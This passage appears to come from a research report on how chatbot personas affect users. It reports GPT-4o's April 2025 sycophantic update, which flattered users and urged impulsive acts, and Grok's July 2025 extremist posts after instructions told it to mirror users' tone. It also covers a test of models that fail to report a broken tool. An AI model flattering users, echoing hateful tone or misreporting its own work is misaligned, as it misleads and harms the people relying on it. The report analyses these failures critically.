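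These links are far weaker than the effect of wording in Zhou and colleagues' trivia task, where participants had almost no information besides the phrase. A hedge in a real conversation may concern one minor point in a long answer, and the user may already know something about the subject. Users who take a hedge seriously may also look the answer up elsewhere, which these records would not show.

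### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job, it says yes, and they reply, "OK, help me write the resignation letter." Biswas and Lin's method would count this as accepting the advice. But the person may have decided a month ago and wanted only the letter, or may want to see how resigning looks on paper and never send the letter. The transcript would be the same in each case. To tell whether the chatbot had influenced the decision, a researcher would have to know what the person thought beforehand and did afterwards.

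Another problem is that Biswas and Lin could use only answers that received a reply, so they had to leave out the last answer in each conversation. Some users will have got what they needed from that answer and acted on it, while others will have given up because they didn't believe it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and it proposes interviewing them afterwards. Luettgau and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. In their study, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Such reports depend on memory and honesty, but they cover what happened after the conversation.

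### Where trials and records agree and differ

Records also can't separate the effect of a persona from the kind of person who chose it. Suppose that trusting users accept 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers and wary users accept 60%, whatever its persona. If 70% of the people who choose a friendly setting are trusting, that group will accept 74% of wrong answers (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60). If only 30% of those who choose a businesslike setting are trusting, that group will accept 66%. The friendly setting would appear to raise acceptance of wrong answers by 8 percentage points, although it has no effect in this example.

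In OpenAI's data on ordinary use, most of the emotional cues that Phang and colleagues looked for appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But in the trial, where the researchers decided who would speak and who would type, voice users did not clearly show more of these cues, and the model's own messages contained more of them in typed conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, so the difference in ordinary use doesn't show that hearing a voice makes people more emotional.

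Findings from trials and conversation records match more closely for heavy users. In both, the people who used ChatGPT most had the most emotional conversations with it, and those conversations were concentrated in a small group. This doesn't show whether the heavy use or the emotional conversations came first, because even in the trial, researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily.

Records are better than trials for finding rare cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude interactions from one week in December 2025, found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations. At that rate, the 31,857 conversations in the MIT and OpenAI trial would have included about 106 with such signs, or roughly 12 for each of its nine combinations of chatbot version and type of topic. That is too few to show whether one persona is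 riskier than another for the people most likely to be harmed.

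## Incident reports: three changes of persona in public use

Trials and conversation records can show how users respond to a persona, but not how a company came to release it. Companies sometimes explain this after a serious failure. OpenAI did so after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did so after its chatbot Grok posted extremist content that July. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users missed the old model's manner. The evidence on this third case comes mostly from press reports and release notes.

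### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

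A new reward can weaken an old one without altering it, because training follows the weighted total. Suppose someone plans to leave their job and sell candles. An honest answer, which warns that their savings would last three months, scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a quarter of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.725 to 0.675. If it has 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These figures are invented, as OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

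OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Offline tests, run without real users, generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's tests for approving releases tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged those tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they had much the same weakness as the new reward. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate sycophantic advice more highly than honest advice, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in such a test.

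For the fourth check, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff tried the model themselves. OpenAI hadn't specifically asked these testers to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the model anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI could judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved only if it knew how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out well.

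By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and it finished about 24 hours later. Some users had the sycophantic model for up to five days.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it".

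In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, hallucination, deception or reliability block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce small changes and explain their known limitations. The release note for the April update had described only "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Five weeks later, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. This time automated monitoring detected the problem, an increase in content flags. OpenAI was already counting these flags, but in April it had no comparable measure of sycophancy.

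### The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac, a technology news site. Users complained on social media that GPT-5 felt colder, less engaging and less useful, The American Bazaar reports. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and gave GPT-5 a warmer tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had mishandled the change, according to Particle News.

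OpenAI also began keeping replaced models available for a time. When GPT-5.1 arrived in November, users could still choose GPT-5 for three months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 with thinking modes for smarter, warmer, candid, quirky chat*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving users 15 days' notice, and left developers' access unchanged.

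One view is that users had lost something they valued. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) describes strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and open rebellion when it changed. People had built habits around ChatGPT's manner, and OpenAI removed it in a day. Some of the complaints were about usefulness, which doesn't indicate emotional dependence, and users can want a friendly tone without wanting to hear falsehoods.

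The opposite view is that the attachment was the problem. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had featured in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models. If people loved it partly because it agreed with them, their affection is poor evidence that it did them good. Kirk and colleagues also found attachment without any detectable benefit to emotional health.

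Both views probably describe some users, but complaints on social media can't show how many users each one describes. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 less sycophantic, among many other changes, so some of the coldness people noticed may have been the model giving less undeserved praise.

Even if OpenAI needed to retire GPT-4o, it could have given users notice, as it later did. Restoring the model only for paying users is also hard to defend, because free users deserved it too if it was valuable, and OpenAI was offering paying customers the more sycophantic model if the attachment to it was harmful.

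### ChatGPT's default tone from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

The table shows how the default tone changed after that first repair. Its sources are OpenAI's release notes and launch posts, including its post on GPT-5.1, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026).

| Date | Model | Change OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | "warmer by default and more conversational" |
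| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone better suited to the context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | "more measured and grounded in tone", with the most important information first |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
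| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "tighter and more to-the-point", with fewer unnecessary emojis and follow-up questions |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers, and corrections where agreeing wouldn't help |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Diagrams and interactive tools within answers; no mention of tone |

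OpenAI first made ChatGPT warmer and then spent much of 2026 removing habits that annoyed people. It made GPT-5.2 more conversational in one update and more measured in another 19 days later. GPT-5.3 Instant then cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath.", which 9to5Mac calls eye-roll-inducing. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to support people in distress, and the phrase might suit them, but not someone with a routine question about a spreadsheet.

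OpenAI has kept its promise to announce small changes, but its 2026 release notes on tone don't mention any drawbacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) does, however, acknowledge that tone problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

Removing caveats can also affect more than tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports some safety trade-offs from the new model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. A later card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), compares several models on difficult prompts. The share of answers about self-harm that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant, while the share for answers about hate rose from 85.2% to 90.4%. The models differ in many ways, so the change of tone may have had little to do with either result.

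The system cards also report the average length of answers on HealthBench, a set of health questions, so readers can check claims about length.

| Model | Average characters per HealthBench answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 1,514 |

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant as more to the point, but its answers were 11% longer than its predecessor's. It may still have been briefer in everyday conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's and scored higher on a test, even before OpenAI adjusted the scores for length. On a version of the test for clinicians, its answers were slightly longer.

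OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the new style with a question about whether someone can cycle to a beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer begins "Probably yes" and is about 180 words long, while GPT-5.6 Sol's begins "Yes" and is about 70. OpenAI prefers the second answer because it keeps only the details the rider needs.

The shorter answer leaves out a warning about dangerous surf, which the rider hadn't asked about, and a caveat about coastal mist, which affects whether the rider would get wet. It also sounds more certain. Steyvers and colleagues found that the certainty an answer expresses strongly affects how much people believe it, so an update that OpenAI describes as more focused could also make users rely more on the chatbot.

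That might be justified if the answers are more often right. On OpenAI's internal test of financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with at least one factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. But the rider can't tell from higher average accuracy whether this particular "yes" deserves more confidence than "probably".

With GPT-6, OpenAI has concentrated on format. Its *ChatGPT release notes* describe answers that can include comparisons, diagrams and working calculators. ChatGPT decides when to use them, though users can also request them (Wheatley, 2026, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*). A calculator could help people check a figure, or it could make a wrong figure look more authoritative. The reader experiments described earlier all used text or conversation, so they can't show which effect is larger.

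### Grok in July 2025

According to an xAI statement quoted by The Post Millennial, an update to the code behind Grok's account on the social network X brought back a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. Grok then posted antisemitic and other extremist messages.

xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. The update was active for 16 hours, according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), which would be until about 3 p.m. At least three hours therefore passed between discovery and removal. xAI took the chatbot offline, apologised, removed the old code and restructured the system.

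To find the cause, xAI ran what it called ablations, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. An ablation involves removing one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour continues. xAI identified three responsible lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One was a statement that Grok tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply. The third was an instruction to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

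xAI's explanation was that these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances in order to be engaging, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Grok mirrored the tone of posts even when they were extremist, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports.

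The lines are mostly about manner, but tone can imply a claim. Suppose someone posts a sneering remark that people from the next town can't drive. A neutral reply might point out that both towns have similar accident rates. A reply that reflects the post's tone has to be sneering too, which is hard to do without implying that the neighbours drive badly. The instruction not to repeat the post then encourages the model to add a new insult, and the line about not fearing to offend removes a reason to hold back. When the original post is hateful, the same instructions can produce new hateful claims.

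The three Grok lines contain no rule like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec that keeps truthfulness fixed while tone adapts.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Its ablations support only part of that. If the posts stop when a line is removed, the line was necessary for the failure, but another model might have refused to follow it. Giving the same lines to several models would show how much Grok's own training contributed.

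### What a company's account can establish

All three cases show that a change of persona can go wrong in a product with a very large audience. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is especially useful because it explains how the failure passed review. It identifies a missing test and a warning the company overruled, neither of which an outsider could have learned about from the model's answers.

None of these accounts measures how often the failure occurred. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many received the faulty update or what share of its answers were sycophantic. Such failures are also reported because they are conspicuous. An update that made a model wrongly agree with users in two more of every hundred answers might never lead to an incident report.

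The companies' explanations of the causes are also hard to check. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part", but it didn't report the most direct test, repeating the training without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. xAI reported a better kind of evidence in its ablations, but it had an interest in blaming old instructions rather than its model. Outsiders can confirm that the bad answers existed, but they would need access to the models and training data to confirm what caused them.

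Nor did either company measure reliance. Nobody knows how many people acted on GPT-4o's encouragement during those days, or believed what Grok posted.

### Sycophancy tests in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy. Wizwand, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better (*Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*). Another Wizwand page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, reports that in early A/B tests, which measured real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

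Three of OpenAI's 2026 system cards report no sycophancy test in the sections where a reader would expect one. These are the safety sections of the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant (May) and GPT-5.6 (August), and the main safety, health and alignment sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September).

The cards do include results from a related test, which OpenAI introduced in October 2025 to measure emotional reliance. In the current version, another AI system plays a difficult user over a long conversation, and OpenAI counts how many of the model's messages comply with its policies on unhealthy attachment. GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as their predecessors, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

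A model could pass that test and still be sycophantic. It might encourage a lonely user to call a friend, then tell them that their hopeless business plan is brilliant. The GPT-6 Astra card also tests for deception, such as whether the model reports that its search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra. This is good evidence that Astra is more honest about its own work, but not that it is more honest about users' ideas.

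In the August card, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on simulated conversations about self-harm, but that undesirable answers did not increase in its online experiments. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to reassuring results from real users than to a warning, but this time the online data covered the harmful behaviour itself and not just whether people liked the model.

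OpenAI promised in 2025 to include sycophancy tests in its release process. In August 2026, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol offers "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but the announcement gave figures only for factual errors. Those figures don't measure how often the model corrects users who are wrong. OpenAI may be running the sycophancy tests without publishing the scores.
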